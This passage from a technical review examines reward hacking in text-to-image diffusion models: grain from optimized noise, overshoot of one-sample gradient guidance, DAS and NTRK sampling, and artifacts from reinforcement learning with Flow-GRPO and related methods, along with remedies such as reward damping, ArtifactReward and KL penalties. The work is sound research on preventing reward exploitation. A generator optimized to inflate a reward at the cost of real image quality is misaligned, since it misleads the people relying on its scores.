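- 256 random directions
- the 65,280 fine values

This takes little extra code, since researchers can apply the wavelet transform to the gradient and set the unwanted part to zero. They would then compare images at equal PickScore, measure their spectra against the base model's, and ask people which they prefer. If high frequencies are the cause, the coarse version should stay clean at scores where the full version shows grain, and the fine version should show grain too. If gradients alone are enough to damage images, the coarse version should also degrade, perhaps through oversaturation or lost content. If the coarse and random versions both stay clean, the number of free values may matter more than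 their frequency.

Changing the noise along influential directions can visibly damage the image. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a generator of small face images in which a few leading directions of the noise carry the dominant structure. Amplifying the noise along these directions produced visible artifacts.

*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. Its method, MoNO, aims to produce more varied images for the same prompt by using gradients to make each new image's features differ from those of earlier images. MoNO changes only the low-frequency part of the starting noise and keeps the length of that part fixed. The paper compares MoNO with versions that have only one of these two constraints, using FLUX.2 klein, a four-step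 generator. Every version took four optimization steps of the same size. CLIP-IQA is a CLIP-based measure of image quality.

| Version | CLIP score | CLIP-IQA | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random noise | 0.338 | 0.630 | 0.313 |
| Low frequencies only, length fixed | 0.332 | 0.610 | 0.294 |
| Low frequencies only, length free | 0.329 | 0.605 | 0.290 |
| All frequencies, length fixed | 0.301 | 0.490 | 0.255 |

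Letting the high frequencies change did far more damage than letting the length change. Shi and colleagues report severe high-frequency artifacts and distorted structures in the images from the all-frequency version. All versions used gradients, so gradient use cannot explain the difference between them. This supports the claim that optimizing high-frequency noise is risky.

This experiment optimized variety, measured with the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. It used no reward model, so it does not show that preference models are oversensitive to high frequencies. Similar artifacts still appeared, which suggests that they may come partly from the generator's response to altered fine noise. The low-frequency version also has fewer free values, so the experiment does not separate the effect of frequency from the effect of dimension.

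In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to optimize the noise for variety, optionally with a reward for quality, and tracked the noise spectrum on SDXL-Turbo over all the GenEval prompts. The noise changed most in the lowest third of the frequencies, while the upper two thirds stayed fairly stable. This agrees with the linear model, in which the gradient with respect to the noise is weaker at high frequencies unless the reward gradient grows to compensate.

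The optimized noise values still followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the noise's power was no longer equal at all frequencies. DNO's penalty would largely miss this change. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses a penalty on the noise's power spectrum to catch such changes.

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) goes further and changes the gradient itself. The method optimizes the starting noise of one-step generators, including FLUX, on the usual preference rewards. Before each update, it takes the Fourier transform of the reward gradient and divides the coefficients into blocks of 16. It then adjusts the coefficients' magnitudes so that the sum and sum of squares of the magnitudes in each block match the values expected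 for white noise. The adjusted gradient still points roughly toward higher reward, but its power is spread evenly over all frequencies.

If the original gradient is mostly coarse, this adjustment makes its fine components relatively stronger. Under a simple version of the high-frequency explanation, that should increase reward hacking. Hwang and Sung instead report less reward hacking, with higher target rewards and no loss on preference scores they had not optimized. With Aesthetic Score on FLUX, the method took 30% as long as the spectrum penalty to reach a similar reward.

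Their check relies on learned scores, which could miss grain. But if the result holds up, an optimizer can avoid the artifacts without freezing high frequencies. SES and MoNO leave the fine noise as an ordinary random draw, while Hwang and Sung's updates resemble random noise at every frequency. Both approaches keep regular patterns out of the fine noise, and that may matter more than whether the optimizer changes it.

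## Guidance that overshoots a simple reward

The failures described so far could come from a reward model that scores unnatural patterns highly, or from noise that the generator never saw in training. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) study a case with neither problem. They replace the images with points from a normal distribution, and the reward model with a quadratic function that has no adversarial patterns because it peaks at one point and falls off smoothly in every direction. Gradient guidance still goes wrong, because the usual way of computing it contains an error.

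### The exact guidance term

The usual goal of guidance is to sample from the reward-tilted distribution:

$$p^*(x_0)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}$$

The reward scale $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts, and equals $1/\beta$ in the KL objective from the first section. Suppose the base model generates one image a thousand times less often than another. The two become equally common under $p^*$ only if $\lambda r$ is higher by $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ for the rarer image. Exact tilting therefore gives some protection against unnatural images, unless the reward model scores them highly enough.

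Sampling from $p^*$ requires the right direction at every noise level. Adding noise to the tilted distribution gives

$$p^*_t(x_t)\;\propto\int p(x_t|x_0)\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0)\,e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\,dx_0\;\propto\;p_t(x_t)\,h_t(x_t),\qquad h_t(x_t)=\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

The expectation covers every finished image that could still emerge from $x_t$. The exact guidance term is $\nabla\log h_t(x_t)$, which the sampler adds to the direction the model already provides. Classifier guidance at a scale of 1 gets this term from a classifier trained on noisy images, but most reward models only accept finished images, so developers have to approximate it.

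A common approximation draws $k$ possible finished images and averages over them:

$$\hat h_t=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{\lambda r(x_0^{(i)})}$$

*GLASS Flows* (2025) gives one way to draw these images. Each draw requires extra computation, so $k$ is often small. With $k=1$, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves $\lambda r(x_0^{(1)})$. The randomness of the single draw averages out over many small steps, but the guidance then follows the average reward instead of the logarithm of the average exponential.

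Ordinary gradient guidance evaluates the reward at the estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of at a random draw. With normally distributed data and a quadratic reward, both give the same average gradient, because the spread of possible finished images does not depend on $x_t$. The results below therefore also apply to the gradient guidance formula in the first section, at least in this simple setting.

### Where the samples end up

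Suppose the data are one-dimensional and normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the reward is $r(x_0)=-(x_0-a)^2$, which peaks at $a$. Exact tilting multiplies the data density by $e^{\lambda r}$, and completing the square shows that the result is also normal. If $u=\lambda v$, tilting moves the mean a fraction $2u/(1+2u)$ of the way from $m$ to $a$ and divides the variance by $1+2u$.

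Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the same problem for the one-sample shortcut. The mean moves by the fraction

$$\sqrt{\pi u}\;e^{-u}\,\mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt u),\qquad \mathrm{erfi}(z)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^z e^{s^2}ds$$

and the variance is multiplied by $e^{-2u}$. A fraction above 1 means that the average sample has gone past the peak of the reward.

| $u$ | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample | Variance factor, exact | Variance factor, one sample |
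|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.076 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 1.261 | 0.143 | 0.002 |

The error is small under weak guidance. The mean goes past the peak once $u$ exceeds about 0.854, and the variance shrinks exponentially.

To see where the error comes from, let $v_t$ be the variance of the finished images that could still emerge from $x_t$. The exact term is then

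$$\nabla\log h_t(x_t)=-\frac{2\lambda}{1+2\lambda v_t}\,\frac{\partial\hat x_0}{\partial x_t}\,(\hat x_0-a)$$

The one-sample shortcut leaves out the denominator, so its push is too strong by a factor of $1+2\lambda v_t$. Early in generation, $v_t$ is close to $v$, and at $u=1$ the push is three times as strong as it should be. By the end, $v_t$ is zero and the push is correct. The exact term is weaker early because the remaining randomness can still produce high-reward images, so moving $x_t$ makes less difference.

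The mean can go past the peak because $\hat x_0$ averages over all possible outcomes. In this setting, that average lies closer to $m$ than the point the noise-free sampler is heading for, so the guidance keeps pushing even when that point has already reached $a$. Flow map reward guidance, another recent method, scores the actual endpoint instead. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that this method never pushes the mean past the peak, but the variance still shrinks exponentially.

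Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the reward was meant to measure. In this toy problem, the reward differs from true quality only in ignoring closeness to the original data. One test uses two-dimensional data with variance 0.5 in each direction, $\lambda=3$, and a reward peak 2.5 from the mean. The formulas give an average reward of −0.64 for exact tilting and −0.38 for the shortcut, up from −7.25 without guidance. But the shortcut's KL divergence from the original data is 11.5, compared with 4.2 for exact tilting. At the same divergence as the shortcut, exact tilting with a larger $\lambda$ would reach a reward of about −0.002. The shortcut is therefore worse than increasing $\lambda$, because it moves the samples much further than their reward requires.

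Kim and Sim's flattening would not remove this error, because a quadratic reward has no narrow peaks to flatten.

### Which frequencies overshoot

In several dimensions, the same formulas apply separately along each principal direction of the data, using that direction's variance. Images and their latents vary most at low frequencies, so if the reward is equally curved in every direction, coarse structure has the largest $u$ and therefore the largest error. Dandapanthula and Boffi do not discuss this consequence.

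Suppose a fine component has one eighth the variance of a coarse one, as in the previous section's example with $\beta=1$, and that $u=1$ for the coarse component. The shortcut moves the coarse component by 1.08 instead of 0.67, and the fine one by 0.23 instead of 0.20. The error would mainly distort color, brightness and layout. A reward much more sharply curved at high frequencies could reverse this, but then the reward model would also be part of the cause.

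### More samples and reward damping

Drawing more finished images reduces the error, and the guidance becomes exact as the number of images approaches infinity. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a trade-off between approximations of the guidance term that need little computation but are biased, and estimates from random draws, which are noisy and need a lot of computation.

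Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for normal data and a quadratic reward, using $k$ samples instead of one changes the results by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. The weights $e^{\lambda r}$ favor the best of the $k$ draws, and the largest of $k$ standard normal values is on average no more than $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. That limit is 2.04 for 8 draws and 3.72 for 1,000. Correcting a large one-sample error may therefore take an exponential number of draws. The bound is less informative for moderate errors, which a few draws might largely correct.

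Their own remedy, reward damping, restores the missing denominator by changing $\lambda$ over time. Let $\tau$ run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image, with the two mixed in proportions $1-\tau$ and $\tau$. For data with the same variance $v$ in every direction, the schedule is

$$\lambda_\tau=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda v_\tau},\qquad v_\tau=\frac{v(1-\tau)^2}{(1-\tau)^2+\tau^2v}$$

This recovers the exact guidance term in that case and needs no extra samples. At $u=1$, the scale starts at $\lambda/3$ and rises to $\lambda$. A constant reduction cannot recover the exact term. For example, lowering $u$ from 1 to about 0.44 would give the one-sample shortcut the correct mean shift of 0.667, but a variance factor of 0.41 instead of 0.33.

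The variance of real images differs between directions and is unknown, so the user has to tune $\sqrt v$. In two-dimensional tests with mixtures of normal distributions, damping restored much of the lost spread and worked better than using eight samples. When the reward had two separate peaks instead of one, damping only partly corrected the error.

The formulas also assume a noise schedule that makes the finished image independent of the starting noise. Practical samplers avoid this schedule because its noise becomes infinite at the start. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that other schedules cause the opposite error, shifting the mean too little and leaving too much variance. In practice the two errors may partly cancel, so guidance may overshoot less than the table suggests.

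### Choosing between clusters

Images for one prompt can fall into distinct groups, such as pictures with a legible sign and pictures without one. Exact tilting changes how often each group appears. The shortcut does this poorly because the finished images it predicts from $x_t$ usually belong to the group the sample is already in. A distant group then has almost no influence on the gradient, however high its reward.

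Dandapanthula and Boffi prove an extreme case. The data form two equal clusters, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 on the positive side and $-R$ on the negative side.

- Exact tilting lands on the positive side with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$.
- Guidance with any finite number of samples lands there half the time.
- Best-of-$n$ selection, which runs guidance $n$ times and keeps the result with the highest reward, lands there with probability $1-2^{-n}$.

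Guidance fails here because the reward is flat on both sides, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and no method that relies only on that gradient could succeed. With a smooth reward, one-sample guidance shifted samples toward the better cluster, and best-of-$n$ selection shifted them further.

Selection also does not reproduce the tilted distribution. It can put too many samples in the better cluster, just as guidance can overshoot within a cluster. If $\lambda R=1$, exact tilting puts 73% of samples in the better cluster, while best of 2 puts 75% there and best of 8 puts 99.6%.

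The two errors can also have opposite effects on variety. In another test, the data were spread evenly over 18 squares of a checkerboard, and the reward was highest near one point. Exact tilting gave a total variance of 0.457, the one-sample shortcut gave 1.930, and eight samples gave 1.397. The shortcut left the samples too spread out because too few moved to the high-reward squares. Dandapanthula and Boffi came closest to the tilted distribution by combining damping with best-of-$n$ selection.

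### Tests on FLUX.1-dev

They then guided FLUX.1-dev with ImageReward and with rewards for blueness and for brightness in one part of the picture. Without damping, the blueness reward turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles, and removed the orange from a fox's fur. Rewarding brightness in a circle at the top right also removed a welder. With damping, the artist and the welder stayed, and the fox kept its orange fur while its sweater and the background turned blue.

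These are low-frequency failures or changes of content. A flat blue picture has almost no fine texture. The ImageReward failures also involved content, such as a missing brush or an ignored instruction to show a miner both above and below ground. Some unguided images also lacked the brush, so guidance may not have caused that fault.

The link between these images and the theory is weaker than it appears. Blueness is a difference of average color values, so it is linear in the pixels, as is the brightness reward. The one-sample shortcut has no error for normal data and a linear reward. Exact tilting with a large enough $\lambda$ would also favor very blue pictures. The shortcut can still have an error here because real images are not normally distributed and the decoder is not linear, but the formulas above do not predict that error.

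The experiments also rescale every guidance gradient to the same length for numerical stability. In the simplest version of the theory, with equal variance in every direction, the shortcut's gradient has the right direction but the wrong length. Rescaling discards that length, so the tests mostly compare schedules for guidance strength.

The strengths themselves were not matched:

| Prompt | Reward | Undamped $\lambda$ | Lower undamped $\lambda$ | Damped $\lambda$, start to end |
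|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welder | Brightness in a circle | 100 | 50 | 33 to 100 |
| Artist | Blueness | 50 | 30 | 33 to 100 |
| Fox | Blueness | 100 | 50 | 33 to 100 |
| Market | ImageReward | 50 | 30 | 67 to 100 |

The starting values follow from the published settings. For the welder, the damped $\lambda$ stays below 50 until about 91% of the way through generation. Since the guidance covers only five steps, the damped run may simply have received weaker guidance. A constant $\lambda$ of about 33 would be a better comparison, and only the artist prompt comes close to having one. For the market, the damped run had stronger guidance throughout, so weaker guidance cannot explain its better colors. With only four images per condition, these tests show that damping can give better pictures but not that it does so by correcting the error in the theory.

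The test of selection used a prompt describing a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward was a vision-language model's confidence that the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table shows this confidence as a probability, averaged over 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, one sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
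| Guidance, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

One-sample guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, although the term usually applies only when the reward goes up. Damping avoided the drop, and selection helped every method. With 16 images to choose from, the four methods scored almost the same, so most of the benefit came from trying more starting noises.

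### Weighted candidates in DAS

Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), from Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, combines guidance and selection during generation. It is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a group of candidates through a series of distributions and repeatedly reweights them. At each denoising step, DAS does the following:

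1. moves every candidate with ordinary gradient guidance and fresh noise
2. predicts each candidate's reward from its estimate $\hat x_0$
3. gives each candidate a weight
4. resamples the group when the weights become uneven, copying candidates with high weights and dropping those with low ones

The weight is

$$w=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}|x_t)}\,\exp\!\Big(\lambda\kappa_{t-1}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big)-\lambda\kappa_t\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)\Big)$$

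Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of the move under the base model, and $m$ is its probability under guidance. The ratio lowers the weight of candidates whose moves are unlikely under the base model, and the exponential favors candidates whose predicted reward has risen. The factor $\kappa_t$ grows from 0 to 1 during generation, so the reward has little effect while $\hat x_0$ is still blurry. Reward damping also starts with weak guidance, although Dandapanthula and Boffi derived it from a different error.

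DAS uses guidance only to propose moves, then corrects the proposals with weights. Kim and colleagues prove that averages over the candidates converge to averages under the reward-tilted distribution as the number of candidates grows. Unlike a single guided sample, the group can also shift between clusters, because resampling drops candidates in low-reward clusters and copies those in better ones. But a small group may contain no candidate from a good cluster, and the proof doesn't establish how many candidates are enough.

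Kim and colleagues compared DAS with fine-tuning methods, including AlignProp, at optimizing Aesthetic Score and PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DAS reached similar or higher target scores. Its images were about as varied as those from gradient guidance and had comparable scores on HPSv2 and ImageReward. This suggests that high rewards are possible without the loss of variety seen in fine-tuning.

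Kim and colleagues say ordinary guidance optimizes the reward too little, which seems to contradict Dandapanthula and Boffi. The toy example from Kim and colleagues also uses quadratic rewards, but its data form several clusters, and guidance produced samples with low rewards. Both results can hold if guidance pushes samples too hard within a cluster and rarely moves them to a better one. The noise schedule could also explain the low rewards, because it can make guidance too weak.

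### Putting the gradient into the noise

Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, locate the problem in how guidance enters the sampling step. Relative to the base model's mean, adding the reward gradient with strength $\lambda_t$ effectively changes a step's random noise from $\epsilon$ to

$$\epsilon+\frac{\lambda_t}{\sigma_t}\nabla_{x_t}r(\hat x_0)$$

The added gradient has structure that random noise lacks. Hwang and colleagues argue that this takes $x_t$ outside the region where the model was trained, lowers image quality and encourages reward hacking. Their method, NTRK, leaves the mean alone and replaces the noise with

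$$\tilde\epsilon=\sqrt{\rho_t}\,w_t+\sqrt{1-\rho_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $w_t$ is a whitened version of the reward gradient and $\rho_t$ sets its share. Whitening makes the gradient resemble random noise while keeping some of its direction. It divides the values into groups, sorts them, and moves any value outside the 99.99% range for true noise back to the edge of that range. Further rounds apply the same test to group averages and to transformed versions of the vector, which catches spatial patterns. True noise passes through almost unchanged. Whitening thus relaxes Hwang and Sung's earlier adjustment, which also alters ordinary noise.

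The table shows results on FLUX from two separate experiments that optimized Aesthetic Score and PickScore. Neither experiment optimized ImageReward. Stepwise selection draws several candidates at each step and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

| Method | Generator runs | Aesthetic Score (target) | ImageReward | PickScore × 100 (target) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 25 | 6.03 | 1.054 | 20.54 | 0.171 |
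| Best-of-$n$ | 500 | 6.73 | 1.142 | 21.46 | 0.688 |
| Gradient guidance with best-of-$n$ | 500 | 6.76 | 1.064 | 21.47 | 0.631 |
| Stepwise selection | 500 | 7.14 | 1.026 | 22.04 | 0.759 |
| DAS | 500 | 6.94 | 1.057 | 21.39 | 0.523 |
| NTRK | 25 | 7.45 | 1.257 | 22.24 | 0.526 |
| NTRK with best-of-$n$ | 500 | 7.97 | 1.167 | 23.27 | 0.737 |

With 25 generator runs, enough for one image, NTRK beat the other methods on both target scores. Each run takes more compute than an ordinary one because it also requires backpropagation, but the advantage is still large. The higher Aesthetic Score also came with a higher ImageReward, which is evidence against simple reward hacking. In the PickScore experiment, NTRK on its own beat stepwise selection on PickScore but scored well below it on ImageReward, so part of the gain may be specific to PickScore.

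Ordinary gradient guidance added almost nothing to best-of-$n$ selection on either target. This result looks more like the weak guidance Kim and colleagues describe than like overshoot. DAS also did little better than best-of-$n$ on Aesthetic Score and slightly worse on PickScore, perhaps because the budget allowed only about 20 candidates.

The exact guidance term also shifts the mean, and for normal data with a quadratic reward this produces exactly the tilted distribution, so shifting the mean is not in itself a mistake. Any method that samples from a different distribution must sometimes take steps that the base model would rarely take. The objection applies when the shift is too large, or when the network is inaccurate in the region the shift leads to.

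Noise that passes the whitening test can also be far from a random draw. Suppose the reward is linear in 65,536 noise values, $\rho_t=0.1$, and the whitened gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the original. One step would still raise the reward by about eight times its standard deviation under random noise. NTRK therefore controls the form of the guidance more than its strength. Unlike DAS, it has no weights to bring the samples back to the tilted distribution.

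## Reinforcement learning without reward gradients

Nearly every method described so far follows the reward's gradient, except SES and methods that only select among finished images. Reinforcement learning is a useful control because it can train a generator on scores alone. If a generator trained this way also produces unnatural texture, reward gradients are not necessary for that texture to appear. Researchers have reported extra texture in such runs, but they judged it by eye. Oversaturation, missing backgrounds and malformed objects are better documented.

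### How scores alone can train a generator

DDPO, a method from 2023, treats denoising as a series of decisions. As He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, describe it, the generator draws each slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a probability distribution and receives a reward only for the finished image $x_0$. The gradient of the average reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x_0,c)\big]=\mathbb E\Big[r(x_0,c)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c)\Big]$$

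This formula contains the reward's value but not its gradient, so it works with any score, including a non-differentiable one such as an object count. If each step is $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t z$ with random noise $z$, the update moves $\mu_\theta$ toward noise that led to high scores and away from noise that led to low ones.

Flow-GRPO, from 2025, adapts the idea to flow-matching models. For each prompt it generates a group of images and replaces each reward $r_i$ with an advantage:

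$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Flow-GRPO makes images that score above their group's average more likely. Each image's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so two images scoring 0.300 and 0.302 get the same advantages, −1 and 1, as two scoring 0.2 and 0.4. Flow-GRPO also adds fresh noise at every step, because flow-matching samplers normally have no randomness after the start. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) used this method to raise Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.97.

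Hong and colleagues cite an earlier paper's hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to reward gradients. They do not test it, and the mathematics gives it only partial support. For one noisy step with mean $\mu$ and a smooth reward,

$$\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb E\big[r(\mu+\sigma z)\,z\big]=\mathbb E\big[\nabla r(\mu+\sigma z)\big]$$

A score-only method estimates the left side. The right side is the reward gradient averaged over nearby images. On average, the optimizer therefore follows a smoothed reward gradient without computing the gradient itself. Like Kim and Sim's flattening, this smoothing suppresses only narrow peaks in the reward.

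The gradient estimate is also very noisy. Suppose the reward is linear in 16,384 noise values, the size of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent. An estimate from 100 images has a cosine similarity of only about 0.08 with the true gradient, and one from 10,000 images about 0.62. A faint pattern spread over thousands of values therefore takes many images to find. But training uses many images, and what the generator learns from one prompt carries over to others. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* used 3,840 images in each of 300 iterations for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using only scores should slow this kind of hacking, but it does not rule it out.

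### Preference rewards and prompt-match rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Janus-Pro is not a diffusion model. It builds an image from a sequence of discrete codes, which may limit the fine texture it can learn to add. They used the following rewards for about 3,000 steps each:

| Reward | What it measures | Effect on scores | Typical images |
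|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference | HPS and Aesthetic Score rose, prompt-match scores fell | Vivid, oversaturated, with striking backgrounds |
| Grounding DINO | Whether an object detector finds what the prompt names | Its own score rose, preference and aesthetic scores fell | Simple scenes centered on the object |
| ORM | Whether a fine-tuned multimodal model thinks the image matches the prompt | As for Grounding DINO | As for Grounding DINO |
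| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Steadier, more moderate gains | Still saturated and unrealistic |

All four runs also produced structural faults, including one in which a human body merged with a bear's head. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

PickScore did not rise consistently under any of these rewards, including HPS, so comparing PickScore with HPS gave some warning even though both are built on CLIP. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, tuning on PickScore raised several other scores.

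For a more independent measure, Hong and colleagues used WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates images for realism, consistency with the prompt and aesthetic quality. The table shows the realism scores, and each arrow shows the effect of adding ArtifactReward, their own remedy, to the training reward.

| Training reward | Janus-Pro 1B | Janus-Pro 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3550 | 0.5470 |
| HPS | 0.4515 → 0.5760 | 0.4745 → 0.6605 |
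| Grounding DINO | 0.4100 → 0.5550 | 0.5170 → 0.6295 |
| ORM | 0.4750 → 0.5600 | 0.5800 → 0.6355 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.4805 → 0.5765 | 0.5697 → 0.6470 |

Every reward made the smaller model's images more realistic by this measure, despite the visible faults. Reward hacking is clearest in the larger model trained on HPS, where realism fell and consistency dropped from 0.4340 to 0.4160.

Combining rewards improved scores on this benchmark more than it visibly improved the images. For the larger model, HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered realism when used alone, but together they raised it above the untrained model's and raised consistency to 0.4780. Hong and colleagues conclude that combining rewards only partly solves the problem, because structural faults and oversaturation remained. Neither reward reliably penalizes malformed objects, so the combination doesn't either.

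### ArtifactReward

ArtifactReward is meant to fill the gap. Hong and colleagues collected about 200 generated images, some with artifacts and some without, and used them to improve a question for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model. They did not change the model's weights. The procedure was:

1. ask the model whether each image contains unrealistic artifacts
2. collect images it gets wrong
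3. have a language model analyze the errors and rewrite the question
4. keep the versions that best predict the human labels, and repeat

The reward is the probability of the answer "no" relative to "yes":

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

On the 202 pairs of clean and flawed images described in the first section, ArtifactReward was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing scorer. Grounding DINO gave the same score to both images in 143 pairs. Hong and colleagues do not say whether they kept these pairs separate from the images used to improve the question, so the 80% could be too high.

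Adding ArtifactReward during training raised realism in every run in the table. It often lowered aesthetic quality, for example from 0.6115 to 0.5470 for the smaller model trained on HPS, probably because the colors became less vivid. On EvalAlign, another benchmark, it raised every faithfulness score. But for the larger model, the published scores for Grounding DINO alone match those for HPS with Grounding DINO, both with and without ArtifactReward, which looks like a copying error.

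The benchmarks all use language or vision-language models as judges, so they may share blind spots with ArtifactReward. Hong and colleagues' example of an improved question covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, but not grain or grids. The study does not test whether the reward would detect grain or grids.

### Leftover noise and added texture

One source of grain in reinforcement learning is unrelated to the reward. Wang and Yu found that the noise Flow-GRPO adds during training remains visible in the images it scores. *MixGRPO* (2025) also reports "grainy" artifacts from sampling with added noise.

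In flow matching, a partly denoised image is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$, where $x_1$ is noise and $t$ is the noise level, which falls from 1 to 0. A step of size $\Delta t$ should leave a noise level of $t-\Delta t$. Flow-GRPO's step is

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=(1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0+\Big(t-\Delta t-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_1$ are the model's estimates of the image and the noise, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The step removes some of the estimated noise to make room for the fresh noise, but not enough. Since independent noises add in squares, the actual noise level is

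$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2+\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t^2}{t}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2}$$

The extra terms vanish for very small steps, but training usually uses a few large steps. In Flow-GRPO, $\sigma_t=\eta\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the randomness. With ten equal steps and $\eta=0.7$, this formula leaves a noise level of about 0.08 after the last step, when there should be none.

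Wang and Yu's method, coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS), removes exactly as much noise as it adds:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=(1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0+(t-\Delta t)\Big(\cos\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\,\hat x_1+\sin\frac{\eta\pi}{2}\,\epsilon\Big)$$

The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the noise level is always $t-\Delta t$, and the last step adds no noise. Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore raised the score from 22.06 to 23.90 with Flow-GRPO's sampler and to 24.25 with CPS.

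In their survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) say that reward models may mistake leftover noise for texture detail, which leads to reward hacking. Wang and Yu make the narrower claim that noisy images get inaccurate scores and rankings, which mislead training.

The narrower claim is more plausible. Images in a group contain roughly the same amount of leftover noise, so subtracting the group's average score cancels most of any bonus for noise. The remaining random variation in the scores should mainly slow learning, and models trained with CPS did learn faster. Wang and Yu also generate their test images without added noise, so the sampler's grain would not appear in them unless the model had learned to produce it.

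Wang and Yu acknowledge that the trained models' images often contain too much detail, which they consider a form of reward hacking. Training on PickScore seemed to add texture, while training on HPSv2 seemed to strengthen high-frequency detail and the rendering of light and shadow. Leftover noise cannot explain the extra detail in their examples from models trained with CPS, because CPS keeps the training images clean.

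Wang and Yu's result is the best evidence here that a generator can acquire unnatural fine detail without reward gradients, but it is weak because they did not measure the frequency spectrum or report human ratings. Too much detail can also mean real but cluttered texture, which differs from the grain Ye and colleagues saw with DNO.

He et al. show noisy images with blurry backgrounds from a model trained with Flow-GRPO. The reward measured how well a text-recognition program could read the words in the picture, and the prompt asked for a storefront with a sign. This score hardly depends on the background, so there is little reason to think that grain raised it. More likely, the background got worse because the reward didn't penalize this, which fits the drift explanation better than the adversarial one.

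### Penalizing distance from the base model

The usual safeguard against reward hacking is a KL penalty. Wang and Yu left it out of most runs because it slowed training, so the extra detail in their images appeared without it. On GenEval, they found the penalty necessary to avoid worse results or collapse.

In a visual comparison, *Explicit Critic Guidance* found similar hacking with and without the penalty once the rewards were comparable. Training on preference scores led to recurring styles and colors, while training on GenEval often removed the background.

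It is somewhat surprising that the penalty only slows training. The reward-tilted distribution is closer to the base model than any other distribution with the same average reward, so the penalty should ideally do more. Either this distribution still contains the hacked images, or training does not get near it.

Combining rewards gave a similar result. Adding HPS to GenEval brought back richer backgrounds and delayed the hacking, but with enough training the shortcuts returned. The paper also recommends early stopping. Combining rewards also lowered the GenEval score. After the same number of iterations, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.9758 when the method optimized GenEval alone, and 0.9241 when it also optimized CLIP score and HPSv2.1.

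He and colleagues apply the KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. For each image $x$ in a batch, they calculate

$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\tfrac12\big[w\big(r_1(x)\big)+w\big(r_2(x)\big)\big]$$

where $w$ is the share of the other images that $x$ beats on a given score. Training optimizes only $r$. The other two scores, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, serve as checks. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the target but only 40% and 50% on the checks, then $U=0.5$, which suggests that its target score is inflated. He and colleagues report that penalizing about 10% of images, those with the highest $U$, is enough to prevent reward hacking.

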